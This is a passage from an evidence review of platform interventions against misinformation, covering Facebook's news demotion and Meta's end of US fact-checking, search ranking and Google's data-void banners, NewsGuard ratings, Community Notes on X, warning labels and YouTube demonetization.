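Talaga and colleagues used outside ratings to sort the outlets by quality. Over the whole period, low-quality outlets averaged 2,924 reactions per post, against 915 for high-quality ones. Under the demotion, engagement fell to similarly low levels for all the outlets, which removed the low-quality outlets' advantage without giving high-quality ones an advantage. Low-quality outlets lost the most because they had started higher, but high-quality ones also lost heavily.

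The effect is hard to detect outside Facebook. The number of monthly visitors to some of the same outlets' websites stayed fairly stable. Talaga and colleagues also cite browsing data from 1.3 million Americans for November 2020, when Facebook adjusted its ranking to favour better news sources. Daily visits to low-quality publishers fell, but their month-to-month traffic barely changed. Evidently, few of these websites' visitors came through Facebook, so r in the exposure formula was small. The 40 outlets were all national, so this may not hold for a local paper that depends on Facebook for its readers.

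### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the researchers counted. The 78% figure from Talaga and colleagues measures reactions per post on Facebook, so readers who found their news elsewhere still count as a loss. If the researchers had looked only at visits to news websites, the demotion would have seemed to do almost nothing. In the vaccine study, Broniatowski and colleagues added up engagement across a whole set of pages and groups, so a reader who moved from a removed page to a surviving one left the total unchanged. The policy would have seemed completely effective if they had looked only at the pages Facebook removed.

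The audiences also differed. People who join an antivaccine group want its content, and many will look for it when it disappears. Someone who sees a news story between two holiday photos probably wasn't looking for news and may not notice when it stops appearing. Substitutes on Facebook mattered too. An antivaccine group could send its members to another group with the same views, but the demotion of news covered every outlet, so readers couldn't switch to a news page that hadn't been demoted.

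Repeat offenders could also escape the fact-checking rule by deleting a post or waiting for their strikes to lapse, whereas newspapers had no comparable way to escape the demotion of news.

### What Meta ended in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop demoting news and political content and would end its fact-checking partnerships in the United States. Mark Zuckerberg accused the fact-checkers of political bias but, as Indicator notes, gave no evidence. Meta's US fact-checking program ended in April 2025, along with the strikes that had led to demotion.

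Elsewhere the fact-checking programme continues. Meta has renewed many contracts until the end of 2026, though often for much less money, according to Indicator. In September 2026 it began testing its own version of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. Its fact-checking partners there will keep working during the test (Loupia, 2026, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*). Meta has suggested that their work could end later (Bell, 2026, *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried*). The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has asked it not to replace fact-checking with notes.

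There is little evidence so far on the effects in the United States. Talaga and colleagues found that reactions to news nearly doubled, from 633 to 1,193 per post, and that only low- and medium-quality outlets gained. But their data stop in mid-February 2025, before American fact-checking ended, so they can show only the effect of returning news to the feed. Even that effect is uncertain, because they put the turning point at 9 December 2024, a month before the announcement, with a margin of error from mid-November to mid-January. The election and the change of president may have caused part of the rise.

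The available figures on fact-checking measure how many posts get a correction. *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. The rate for posts on X was 20.5%. Mantzarlis helped set up Meta's fact-checking programme in 2016 and is not a neutral observer, but the count is simple. Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as under the old programme. Both figures can be right if volunteers correct more posts than the fact-checkers did but choose different ones.

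Neither figure shows whether Americans now see more from the sources that Facebook used to demote. Meta also reports 1.4 million contributors and more than 50,000 published notes, but Mündges (2026) argues in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that these numbers reveal little about effectiveness. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues warn that exposure could increase considerably without penalties on sources. Because the penalties continue outside the United States, researchers could test this by comparing how many people see the same repeat offenders' posts in America and elsewhere, but they would need Meta's view counts.

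## Search engines: moving results down and warning about poor ones

YouTube and Facebook demote items that people mostly come across without asking for them. Even though search engine users have typed a question, most of them click near the top of the results, and a result that moves down even one place loses many of its visitors.

### How much position matters

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for demoting rival price-comparison sites in its search results while showing its own service, Google Shopping, at or near the top. The Commission's press release on the decision, *Antitrust* (2017), reports that on desktop computers the ten results on the first page receive about 95% of clicks on unpaid results. The top result gets about 35% and the first result on page two about 1%.

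Those shares don't measure the effect of demotion, because Google tries to put the most useful page first, and a very useful page would attract plenty of clicks from fifth place too. The Commission therefore also tested moving the same result, and found that a first result shifted to third place loses about half its clicks. That loss is caused by position, since the page's relevance hasn't changed, but it covers a move of only two places. A site that drops from the top to page two will lose more than half its clicks, though the gap between 35% and 1% overstates the loss because part of it reflects differences in relevance.

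*An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured the same effect without Google's help. For five months from September 2023, 85 volunteers used a browser extension that randomly chose how to arrange the results of each search before the page appeared. When the extension left the page unchanged, the first result received 43% of clicks. When it swapped the first two results, the original first result received 24%. Swapping the first and third results reduced the original first result's share by 27 percentage points, or more than half, which is close to the Commission's estimate.

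Whichever result was first got the most clicks on average, but Google's original top result got more clicks in that position than the results that replaced it. Users were therefore responding to relevance as well as position. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted by email, and few of their everyday searches can have concerned contested topics. Still, these were real searches on the live site, and early testers gave no sign of noticing the changes.

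The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival price-comparison site appeared on average only on page four of Google's results. It cited certain sites that had suddenly lost 80% of their visitors from Google in France, 85% in Britain and as much as 92% in Germany. Some recovered part of their traffic, but none recovered all of it. The Commission chose these examples for a case it was bringing, and Google disputed its reasoning. Google's general counsel, Walker (2017), wrote in *The European Commission decision on online shopping* that people usually prefer links straight to a product over links to a site where they have to search again. If so, the rivals would have lost some visitors under any ranking that followed users' wishes.

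The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the decision in *Google and Alphabet v Commission (Google Shopping)* (2024). Its summary of the case includes the finding that apps, direct visits, social networks and other search engines could not effectively replace the traffic that the sites had lost from Google. In the exposure formula, r was large and s was small. The American news outlets that Facebook demoted were in the opposite position, because few of their websites' visitors had come from Facebook.

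### The piracy experiment

Rival price-comparison sites offer much the same thing, so users may not care which one they open. The effect of demotion is harder to predict when people have a reason to prefer the demoted result. Film and music companies had long asked Google to demote sites offering pirated copies, and some technology writers replied that anyone who wanted a free copy would click through a couple of pages to get it.

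Sivan, Smith and Telang (2019), in *Do Search Engines Influence Media Piracy?*, tested this with their own search engine. They recruited Americans from a survey panel, asked them to pick a film they wanted to see from a list of 50, and gave them a $20 prepaid card. Participants then used the search engine to look for the film and reported where they got it. They kept the film and any money left on the card, so choosing a pirated copy saved them the film's price, about $10 on average.

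The search engine took the first 100 results from a major search engine and assigned each participant at random to one of three versions:

- The control group saw the results unchanged.
- In the legal version, the first three results on each of the ten pages offered legal copies, and legal links also replaced every pirate link on the first page.
- In the pirate version, the first three results on each page offered pirated copies, and pirate links replaced every legal link on the first page.

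In the experiment, which 196 people completed, 80% of the control group obtained the film legally. The share was 94.4% when legal links were promoted and 56.9% when pirate links were promoted. Participants could still find the other links on later pages, but many did not go that far.

A second experiment added milder versions that changed only the top three results on the first page. Its 234 participants were aged 18 to 25 and were in college or had spent at least two years there.

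| Search results shown | Legal copies, general sample | Legal copies, students |
|---|---|---|
| Pirate links promoted on every page | 56.9% | 39.2% |
| Pirate links in the top three places only | not tested | 47.7% |
| Unchanged | 80.0% | 61.9% |
| Legal links in the top three places only | not tested | 75.5% |
| Legal links promoted on every page | 94.4% | 91.7% |

The student figures follow the expected order, but each group had only 42 to 51 students, and chance could explain the differences between the mild versions and the control group. The result is firmer for the strong versions, which removed all links of one kind from the first page. For people who never turn to page two, this is closer to excluding those links than demoting them.

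The most surprising finding is that promoting legal links greatly increased purchases among people whose first search suggested that they wanted a pirated copy. In the general sample, 15 of 17 such people bought the film when legal links were promoted, compared with 4 of 12 in the control group. Among students, the numbers were 10 of 14 and 0 of 13. Combined, that is 25 of 31 compared with 4 of 25, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Smaller differences in these groups mean little. For example, 7 of 15 students who looked for pirated copies and saw pirate links in the top three places bought the film, a higher share than in the control group, and it is hard to see why promoting piracy would increase purchases.

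People noticed that the results were not what they wanted. Those whose first search suggested they wanted to buy a legal copy ran 4.2 searches on average when the engine promoted pirate links, compared with 2.7 in the control group. Some then gave up looking for a legal copy and took the pirated one.

Buying legally was less of a sacrifice than usual in the experiment because participants were spending money they had just received. Sivan and colleagues report consistent results from a third experiment that paid participants only $1.50, so the money is a less likely explanation. Their research programme receives donations from the Motion Picture Association of America, which wanted Google to demote pirate sites, but they say it had no control over the work. A single search also can't show what people do after months of demotion. A regular user of pirate sites might bookmark one and stop using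 search engines to find films.

### From choosing a film to believing a claim

The piracy result probably overstates how much demotion can affect committed believers. A would-be pirate can get the film they wanted by paying for a legal copy, but someone looking for proof that a vaccine is dangerous won't find it on a health agency's page, and so has more reason to keep searching. They may also open the page and disbelieve it. The result may be a better guide to people who have heard a claim but have no settled view, because they are not looking for one particular answer.

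Search results can change what people conclude. *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which users were less likely to answer a question correctly after seeing results that leaned towards incorrect information, and more likely to when the results leaned towards correct information. It also describes the "search engine manipulation effect", the tendency to trust whichever view most of the results support. Both findings concern the mix of results on the page, so demoting one poor source is unlikely to change beliefs much if a similar one takes its place.

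Position alone seems to affect which results people open but not how much they trust them. Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024), in *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, showed 3,196 Americans mock result pages about Covid-19 with the accurate results in random order. Each place further down the page cut the odds of a click on an accurate result by 16%, but position did not affect how trustworthy participants rated a result. This suggests that readers don't treat a low position as a judgment on the source, so demoting a site reduces its visitors without making those who still reach it trust it less.

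In some conditions the researchers also put a false result among the top three, and only 2.6% of the people who saw one clicked on it. This is only partly reassuring, because the false results made extreme claims, like "Covid is a hoax", and the participants were younger, more liberal and more supportive of vaccination than Americans in general. Few of them needed a ranking to protect them from such claims, and the experiments do not show how they would have responded to subtler falsehoods.

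### Searching to check a false story

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) reported less comforting results in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, which used real articles that were popular at the time. In the first of five experiments, about 3,000 Americans judged news stories within 48 hours of publication, and the researchers encouraged a random half to search online before deciding. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same stories, and the researchers used their most common verdict as the standard. Participants encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading story as true, a relative increase of 19%.

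In three further experiments, participants rated a story, searched and rated it again. The increases were similar, at around 7 points, including for stories about Covid-19 and stories three to six months old. In one of these experiments, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a story false switched to "true" after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true switched to "false".

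In the fifth experiment, the researchers recorded the results Google displayed. Searches about false stories brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of participants, compared with 15% for true stories. The researchers defined "unreliable" using ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists score news sites. Searching raised belief in false stories by 10.7 points overall, but the increase was concentrated among people whose results included a fair number of unreliable sites. Those who saw only highly rated sites were no more likely to believe the false story than people who had not searched.

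People who saw better results were just as likely to believe the false claim as people who did not search, which suggests that the better results did not correct their beliefs. Removing poor sources may prevent a search from misleading people without helping them correct what they already believe.

Even that is tentative, because Google's good and bad results were not assigned at random but depended partly on what people typed. About 9% of queries were the story's headline or web address, and 77% of those brought up an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false story claimed that America faced an "engineered famine". An unreliable site appeared for 63% of searches that included that phrase, but for none that mentioned famine without the word "engineered". People with weaker digital skills were more likely to paste in the headline, and they might have been easier to convince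 regardless of what Google showed them.

Searching also increased belief in true stories, by 15 points in the fifth experiment. In that experiment and the first, it seems to have made people more likely to believe news in general. In two of the experiments where participants rated each story twice, the effect on true stories was small and statistically uncertain, so searching mainly increased belief in false ones.

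Scientific American's *How Search Engines Boost Misinformation* reports two objections from outside researchers. Danaë Metaxa of the University of Pennsylvania points out that people in the experiments did not choose whether to search, as they would in daily life. Joel Breakstone of Stanford University notes that the fact-checkers sometimes disagreed, and that searching increased belief more for the stories they disagreed about. Some of the measured harm may therefore come from stories that were confusing rather than plainly false. This matters especially for contested content, where people counted as rating a false story true may sometimes have been disagreeing with four of six fact-checkers.

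At least one study suggests the opposite. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average credibility rating for the videos' content then fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already doubted the videos before searching, which may partly explain the result. Searching probably helps when good material exists and people find it. The experiments by Aslett and colleagues used new stories with distinctive wording, for which search results often lacked good material.

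### Data voids

A data void is a search query for which little reliable material exists. Some arise by accident, for instance in the first hours after a disaster. People create others deliberately by coining a phrase, publishing pages that use it and urging others to look it up. Reputable outlets don't use the phrase, so the search engine can rank only those pages and copies of them.

Demotion does not work well in a data void, because a search engine can push a bad page down only by moving another up, and the next page is just as bad. The engine can instead return fewer results, answer a broader question than the user typed, or leave the results alone and warn the user. An AI assistant that searches the web will run into the same voids. It can avoid some by rewording the query, as the searchers who left out "engineered" did. If it searches for the user's exact phrase, it may turn a page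 of dubious links into one confident answer.

In 2020, Google introduced a warning banner for results that don't match the query well. It added one for rapidly changing results in 2021 and one for results of doubtful quality in 2022. The 2022 banner told users that some results "may not have reliable information on this topic".

In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) measured how often these banners appeared. They collected 1.4 million search queries that people had shared as links on social media, often to persuade others to look something up, and ran them all on Google in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, but at least 98% of those banners were only notices that the results were a poor match. The low-quality banner appeared for 0.021% of queries in the first round (301 queries)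 and 0.015% in the second.

The researchers estimated that Google's low-quality banner should have appeared far more often. They trained a model on the result pages where Google had shown the banner and used it to look for similar pages. Counting only pages the model identified with at least 90% confidence, they found 58 times as many low-quality data voids as banners in the first round and 29 times as many in the second. A model that looks for something this rare can produce many false alarms, but a simpler count gave a similar total. In the first round, 0.83% of queries returned pages whose websites had an average quality score of 0.5 or less out of 1, about 40 times the number of banners.

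These percentages apply to the kind of search that someone promoting a conspiracy theory might recommend, not to searches in general, because the queries are not typical of what people type into Google.

The banner was also inconsistent. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 queries 73 times, a little over four hours apart. Forty queries produced the banner every time, 166 never did, and 90 produced it only some of the time, often even though the results were nearly the same. It was easy to avoid, too. Adding "site:" and a web address to a Google search restricts it to that website, and no query with such a restriction triggered the low-quality banner. One shared link opened a search for a Covid vaccine "detox" only on Natural News, a site with a quality score of zero. Someone who clicks on a ready-made link may not notice the restriction, although Google may reasonably assume that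 people who type one themselves know what they are asking for.

### Why Google dropped the banner

By September 2024 the low-quality banner had disappeared, without any announcement and shortly before an American presidential election. Google told Platformer (*Google gives up on data voids*) that after it improved its ranking, the banner appeared extremely rarely and was often a false alarm. It declined to say what the improvement was, and said the researchers' queries were a tiny and unrepresentative fraction of searches.

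The data provide little evidence that better ranking had made the banner unnecessary. The average quality score across all queries rose only from 0.782 to 0.792 between the first round and the last. For queries that had triggered the banner in both of the first two rounds, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.619 after the banner disappeared.

Google's complaint about false alarms is more plausible. In the first round, only 17.9% of the result pages with a low-quality banner had an average score of 0.5 or less. An average can hide one terrible result at the top of the list, so not all the other banners were mistakes. Still, by this measure the banner missed more than 99% of the poor result pages, and most of the pages it marked were not especially poor. Google could have tried to improve the banner. danah boyd, who helped develop the idea of data voids, told Platformer that fighting manipulation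 is a constant contest and that giving up a tool looked like an invitation to manipulators.

### What a warning does to accurate results

False alarms matter more if warnings make people doubt good information, and some evidence suggests they can. In their third experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed 1,200 people search results for Covid-19 questions on which medical sources disagreed, such as whether wearing two masks helps. The researchers attributed the results to websites that most people would not recognise. One group saw Google's banner saying the results were changing quickly, another saw the researchers' own banner saying the sources' reputations were unknown, and a third saw no banner.

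Google's banner had no effect on trust, but the researchers' banner lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. It may have lowered trust in false results as well, but too few people rated those to be sure. If it lowered trust in both equally, it made people more suspicious without helping them tell accurate results from false ones.

Neither banner was the low-quality one that Google withdrew, although the researchers' wording is closer to it. Robertson and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which warnings generally helped people judge biased or low-quality search results, so the loss of trust is not inevitable. It can arise because a banner above ten results doesn't show which of them to doubt, so a cautious reader will doubt them all. This does little harm in a true data void, where hardly anything on the page is accurate. It does more harm on pages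 where most of the results are sound, and judging by the quality scores in the 2023 data, Google may often have put its low-quality banner on such pages.

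## Reliability labels on news sites and notes on posts

Some labels are more specific than Google's banners. A NewsGuard rating applies to everything a website publishes, while a Community Note on X applies to one post. The rating is already in place when a site publishes its next false article, but it also appears beside accurate ones. A note addresses the claim in the post, but somebody has to write it first, and by then many people have seen the post.

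### How NewsGuard scores a site

NewsGuard's journalists judge each site on nine criteria. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* gives their weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Has effective practices for correcting errors | 12.5 |
| Handles the difference between news and opinion responsibly | 12.5 |
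| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Clearly labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Reveals who is in charge | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard gives a site either all the points for a criterion or none, and calls the site unreliable if its total is below 60. Before publishing a rating, NewsGuard asks the publisher to comment on any criterion the site seems to fail. At least one senior editor and the company's co-chief executives review every rating.

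The score measures journalistic practice as well as accuracy. A site that failed the two heaviest criteria and passed the rest would score 60, which NewsGuard calls "credible with exceptions". A site that published nothing false would score 57.5, and count as unreliable, if it mixed news with opinion, never issued corrections and did not name its owner, editors or writers. Small, highly partisan sites often lack such journalistic practices and so score lower, according to the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. It also says that NewsGuard's ratings agree with those of other organisations that rate news sites.

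Ratings can also influence publishers. NewsGuard reports that more than 2,000 sites have improved their practices after dealing with its analysts. Some of these improvements, such as naming an owner, may not make the articles more accurate.

### The browser trial

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested whether the ratings change what people read and believe. In May and June 2020, they offered a random group of Americans an incentive to install NewsGuard's browser extension. At the time, the extension marked links in search results and social media feeds with a green shield for reliable sites and a red one for unreliable sites. A total of 3,337 people completed both surveys, and 968 participants also shared their web browsing records. Compliance was good, with 80% of the treatment group passing checks that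 the extension was running at both the start and the end.

After three to four weeks, the labels had produced no detectable shift from unreliable to reliable news. All the estimated effects on browsing were smaller than 0.08 standard deviations. The labels also had no measurable effect on trust in the media or on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65% of those with browsing records had not visited any unreliable news site in the weeks before the trial, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6 out of 100. They may also have seen few labels when choosing a link, because the median participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

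The result was different for the tenth of participants who had been reading the least reliable news. The average score of their news rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after it, when NewsGuard had started charging and the free shields no longer showed ratings. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these people had gradually learned which sites to avoid. But they were fewer than 100 of the 968 participants, divided between two groups, and the researchers made this comparison only after finding no average effect. In a planned test of whether the effect depended on how much unreliable news people read, they found no consistent pattern.

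NewsGuard (2022) headlined its announcement with the improvement among heavy users and said that wider use of its ratings by platforms would have "a meaningful impact" on the spread of misinformation. The evidence is too weak to support that claim, but heavy users are the right people to study next. Another trial could recruit many more of them. It would need to test the numerical scores that, according to NewsGuard's *Note to Users*, have replaced the red and green marks.

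Source labels seem to work better in more artificial settings. *Source-credibility information and social norms improve truth discernment* reports that credibility information helped people tell true posts from false ones in a simulated social media feed. Unlike participants in such a study, people scrolling through their own feeds may not see the labels or have a reason to think about accuracy.

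### How a Community Note becomes visible

After a volunteer writes a Community Note, others rate it as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows the note to everyone only if people with different viewpoints rate it as helpful. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) explains that the algorithm infers these viewpoints from patterns in the ratings, then gives little weight to helpful ratings that those viewpoints would predict. A note with 200 helpful ratings from people who usually agree with one another might therefore stay hidden, while a note with far fewer from people who usually disagree might appear.

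This rule makes it harder for one political camp to control the notes, but most notes never appear. In *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), 87.9% of notes on health-related posts never got enough ratings for a verdict. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and that notes on politics and health were more likely to disappear than others.

The shortage of ratings is getting worse. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), volunteers submitted 1.59 times as many notes in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, but ratings per note fell by 35%. The total number of ratings therefore barely grew.

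Wack and Warren (2026) suggest in *Fact-check?* that few doubtful posts get a visible note. They collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. Volunteers had written a note on 15.6% of these posts, but only 3.3% had a visible one. Many of the posts didn't need correcting, since Grok judged about half to be true when it gave a clear verdict. But even if every visible note was on a post that Grok would have called false, fewer than one in ten of those posts had one.

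### Why late notes have little effect

X does not automatically demote a post that receives a note, according to *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025). A note can still reduce the post's reach if readers decide not to repost it, and X's ranking may then respond to the lower engagement.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, estimated the size of this effect from 40,078 posts that had attracted at least one proposed note between March and June 2023. Notes became visible on 6,757 of them. The researchers compared each of these posts with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of posts whose notes never appeared. They chose the weights so that the control's views, likes and reposts followed those of the noted post until its note appeared. They then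 estimated the note's effect from the difference between the post and its control after that point.

Two days after the note appeared, the average noted post had 2.73 million views and 1,975 reposts, compared with an estimated 2.89 million views and 2,234 reposts without the note. Over the whole life of the post, views were 5.5% lower and reposts 11.6% lower. Counting only activity after the note appeared, views were 13.5% lower and reposts 46.1% lower.

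Notes have a small total effect because they arrive late. Judging from the figures, nearly 60% of the views and three quarters of the reposts had already happened when the note appeared. In the exposure formula, r is the share of views still to come, about 0.41, and d is 0.135, so total views fall by 5.5%.

Speed makes a large difference:

| Time from post to visible note | Fall in later reposts | Share of reposts still to come (implied) | Fall in total reposts |
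|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

When a note was added more than 47 hours after a post, later views were 13.6% higher than expected, perhaps because the note drew attention to a post people had stopped viewing. Slaughter and colleagues caution that posts that got notes quickly may differ in other ways from those that got them slowly, so the table does not prove that adding a particular note sooner would have the effect shown.

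Another possible problem is that volunteers had not agreed that the comparison posts needed a note, so these posts may have been less misleading than the noted ones. But the results were similar when the researchers used only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly.

Delay may also explain why other findings seem to conflict. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that one team first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61%, but found no effect on engagement with misinformation in a later analysis. A note that appears late can be effective for the people who see it but have little effect on total engagement.

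X has since sped up the display of notes and now automatically adds an existing note to other posts with the same image or link. Both changes should help, but *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median wait of 15.3 hours between a post and its first helpful note.

### Authors keep their followers and their habits

A public correction might still be worthwhile if it made authors lose followers or become more careful. In *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty*, Bobek and Pröllochs (2025) tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts around the publication of 3,516 posts in 2024. They compared accounts whose posts had a visible note with accounts whose posts had none, or none yet, and found no meaningful loss of followers. They excluded accounts with more than ten notes, so the result may not hold for the accounts that receive notes most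 often.

Slaughter and colleagues found that notes shortened chains of reposts by more than the drop in the number of reposts alone would explain. This suggests that notes have more influence on people who see a post through someone else's repost than on the author's own followers, who may already share the author's views.

Corrected users also keep posting misleading content about as often as before. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, first released in August 2026, found this by tracking 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared. After a first correction, the number of original posts changed by −0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 2.6%. An AI model judged which posts were misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading beforehand posted 10.2% more after being corrected.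 They also seemed to produce more misleading posts, but that result is less certain.

### What people infer from a missing label

Labels could also do harm by making everything without one look more trustworthy. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, argue that this can be a reasonable inference. Suppose a reader thinks that a share p of headlines are true and that fact-checkers label a share c of the false ones, and never label a true one by mistake. For that reader, the probability that an unlabelled headline is true is:

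p ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (1 − c)]

Suppose half of all items are true, and fact-checkers label 75% of the false ones and none of the true ones. An unlabelled item then has an 80% chance of being true. If fact-checkers label only 5% of the false items, that chance is 51%, so a missing label is almost no evidence that an item is true. People who overestimate how many false items fact-checkers catch therefore give unlabelled items too much credibility.

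In the first of two experiments, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of headlines. Some participants saw a notice on half of the false headlines saying that fact-checkers disputed the story. On a scale from 0 to 1, the notice lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines that carried it by about 0.03 and raised the perceived accuracy of headlines without it by about 0.01. Both effects are tiny, but when the researchers asked some participants what a missing notice meant, 21.5% answered that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

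The second experiment had 1,568 participants and used a bold "FALSE" stamp on three quarters of the false headlines. Without any stamps, people said they would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. With the stamps, they said they would consider sharing 16.1% of the stamped false headlines but 36.2% of the unstamped ones.

The stamps still did more good than harm, since average willingness to share false headlines fell from 29.8% to about 21%. If the effect on unstamped headlines stayed the same size, stamping fewer than about a third of false headlines would increase the sharing of false headlines overall. But the effect should shrink as stamps become rarer, if people notice how rare they are.

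Other evidence is mixed. *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (2023) describes an experiment in which labels on specific false headlines had no adverse effects, but a general warning about misinformation lowered belief in true headlines. Slaughter and colleagues could not test for that effect on X.

Pennycook and colleagues also found that when true headlines carried a "TRUE" stamp, unlabelled ones no longer gained credibility from the warnings on others, presumably because people could see that nobody had checked them. NewsGuard similarly scores good sites as well as bad ones, but X never shows the public a Community Note confirming that a post is accurate. Wack and Warren counted 2,981 such notes that volunteers had written on the posts in their sample.

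In their review *Misinformation warning labels are widely effective*, Martel and Rand (2023) conclude that warnings generally reduce belief in false content and its spread, regardless of people's political party. Their later analysis, *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), combines 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warnings reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and sharing by 24.7%. Among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers, they reduced belief by 12.9% and sharing by 16.7%.

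These experiments are good evidence against the claim that distrustful people ignore warnings or react against them. They do little to resolve the worry about unlabelled items, because a high proportion of the false posts in them carried warnings, which isn't true on platforms. Rand also worked on the implied truth experiments, so the two sets of findings don't come from rival camps.

*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong* (Horne and Nevo, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,313 participants, in which people relied on warnings when deciding which news to trust, including warnings that the researchers had deliberately misplaced. When content is contested, a label that influences readers can therefore spread the labeller's mistake.

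### Scores beside an AI assistant's sources

On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its extension now shows scores beside the sources that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini cite. In its example, ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS in an answer about Ukrainian border crossings, and the extension shows TASS's score of 15 out of 100. The extension costs $4.95 a month and covers more than 13,000 sites.

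The announcement reports no trial of whether these scores change what users believe or which links they open. The 2020 trial is a poor substitute because it tested coloured shields beside links that people could choose between. A chatbot user gets a finished answer, and the score appears after the assistant has chosen and used its sources. A low score may make the user doubt the answer, but it doesn't replace the weak source with a better one.

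The scores might have more effect in an assistant's answer than in the browser trial, since an answer with three or four citations puts the ratings in front of the reader. They could also reassure people too much. A score of 100 describes the publisher's general practices, but the assistant may still have misread the article. If someone asks about the cancer diet and the assistant cites the seller's website, which NewsGuard may never have rated, the user could take the missing score as a sign that nothing is wrong.

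In a useful trial, researchers would show the scores to a random half of users, then ask all users which claims they believe. Some of the assistant's answers would cite unrated sites, and others would misreport what highly rated sites say.

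## Cutting off advertising money

Demonetization aims to stop people who publish false stories for profit by cutting off their advertising income. How well this can work depends on how much of that income a service controls and how consistently the service cuts it off.

### How contested sources earn money

Much website advertising is automated. An advertiser gives an agency a budget, and the agency's software bids for space on ad exchanges, marketplaces that sell each slot as a page loads. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened a lawsuit described below, an average campaign runs on 44,000 websites. Nobody can check that many sites by hand, so agencies use block lists, approved lists and source ratings to keep their clients' ads away from embarrassing material, a practice the industry calls "brand safety".

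Creators on YouTube can earn a share of the revenue from ads that YouTube sells. YouTube began sharing this revenue in 2008 and decides which videos qualify. Many creators also have income that YouTube doesn't handle. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (Hua, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) sorts this income into donations through services such as Patreon and PayPal, commission on products that viewers buy through a link, sales of the creator's own goods and services, and cryptocurrency donations. To seek this income, a creator only needs to put a link in the text under the video.

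| Income | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|
| Ads on the publisher's own website | Advertisers, agencies and ad exchanges |
| A share of ad revenue on YouTube or Facebook | The platform |
| Tips through the platform's own tools | The platform |
| Donations and subscriptions through outside services | The outside service |
| Commission and merchandise | The retailer or manufacturer |
| Cryptocurrency donations | Hardly anyone |

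YouTube could ban the links, but as far as Hua and colleagues knew, it had no rules on these outside sources of income in January 2022.

The exposure formula also applies to income. Suppose a channel gets half its money from YouTube's ads (r = 0.5), YouTube cuts off all of that money (d = 1), and donations replace 40% of the loss (s = 0.4). The channel's income falls by 30%. A channel that relies on donations might lose very little.

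### YouTube channels without ads

YouTube doesn't publish a list of the videos it has demonetized. *Conspiracy Brokers* (2022) tried to infer which ones they were by visiting conspiracy videos repeatedly and recording whether an ad appeared. Conspiracy videos that carried ads showed one on roughly 20% of visits, compared with almost 50% for a control set. At a rate of 20%, only about one video in 800 would show no ad in thirty visits by chance. Yet 182 channels had some videos that carried ads and others that showed none in thirty or more visits, so YouTube was very probably demonetizing individual videos.

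The conspiracy videos with ads averaged 42,776 views, and the apparently demonetized ones averaged 11,811. The researchers suggest that YouTube may recommend videos more often when it can sell ads on them. But YouTube had also been demoting borderline videos since 2019, and a video that comes close to breaking the site's general rules may well break its stricter rules for advertising. The difference in views could therefore come from the demotion or from the videos' appeal.

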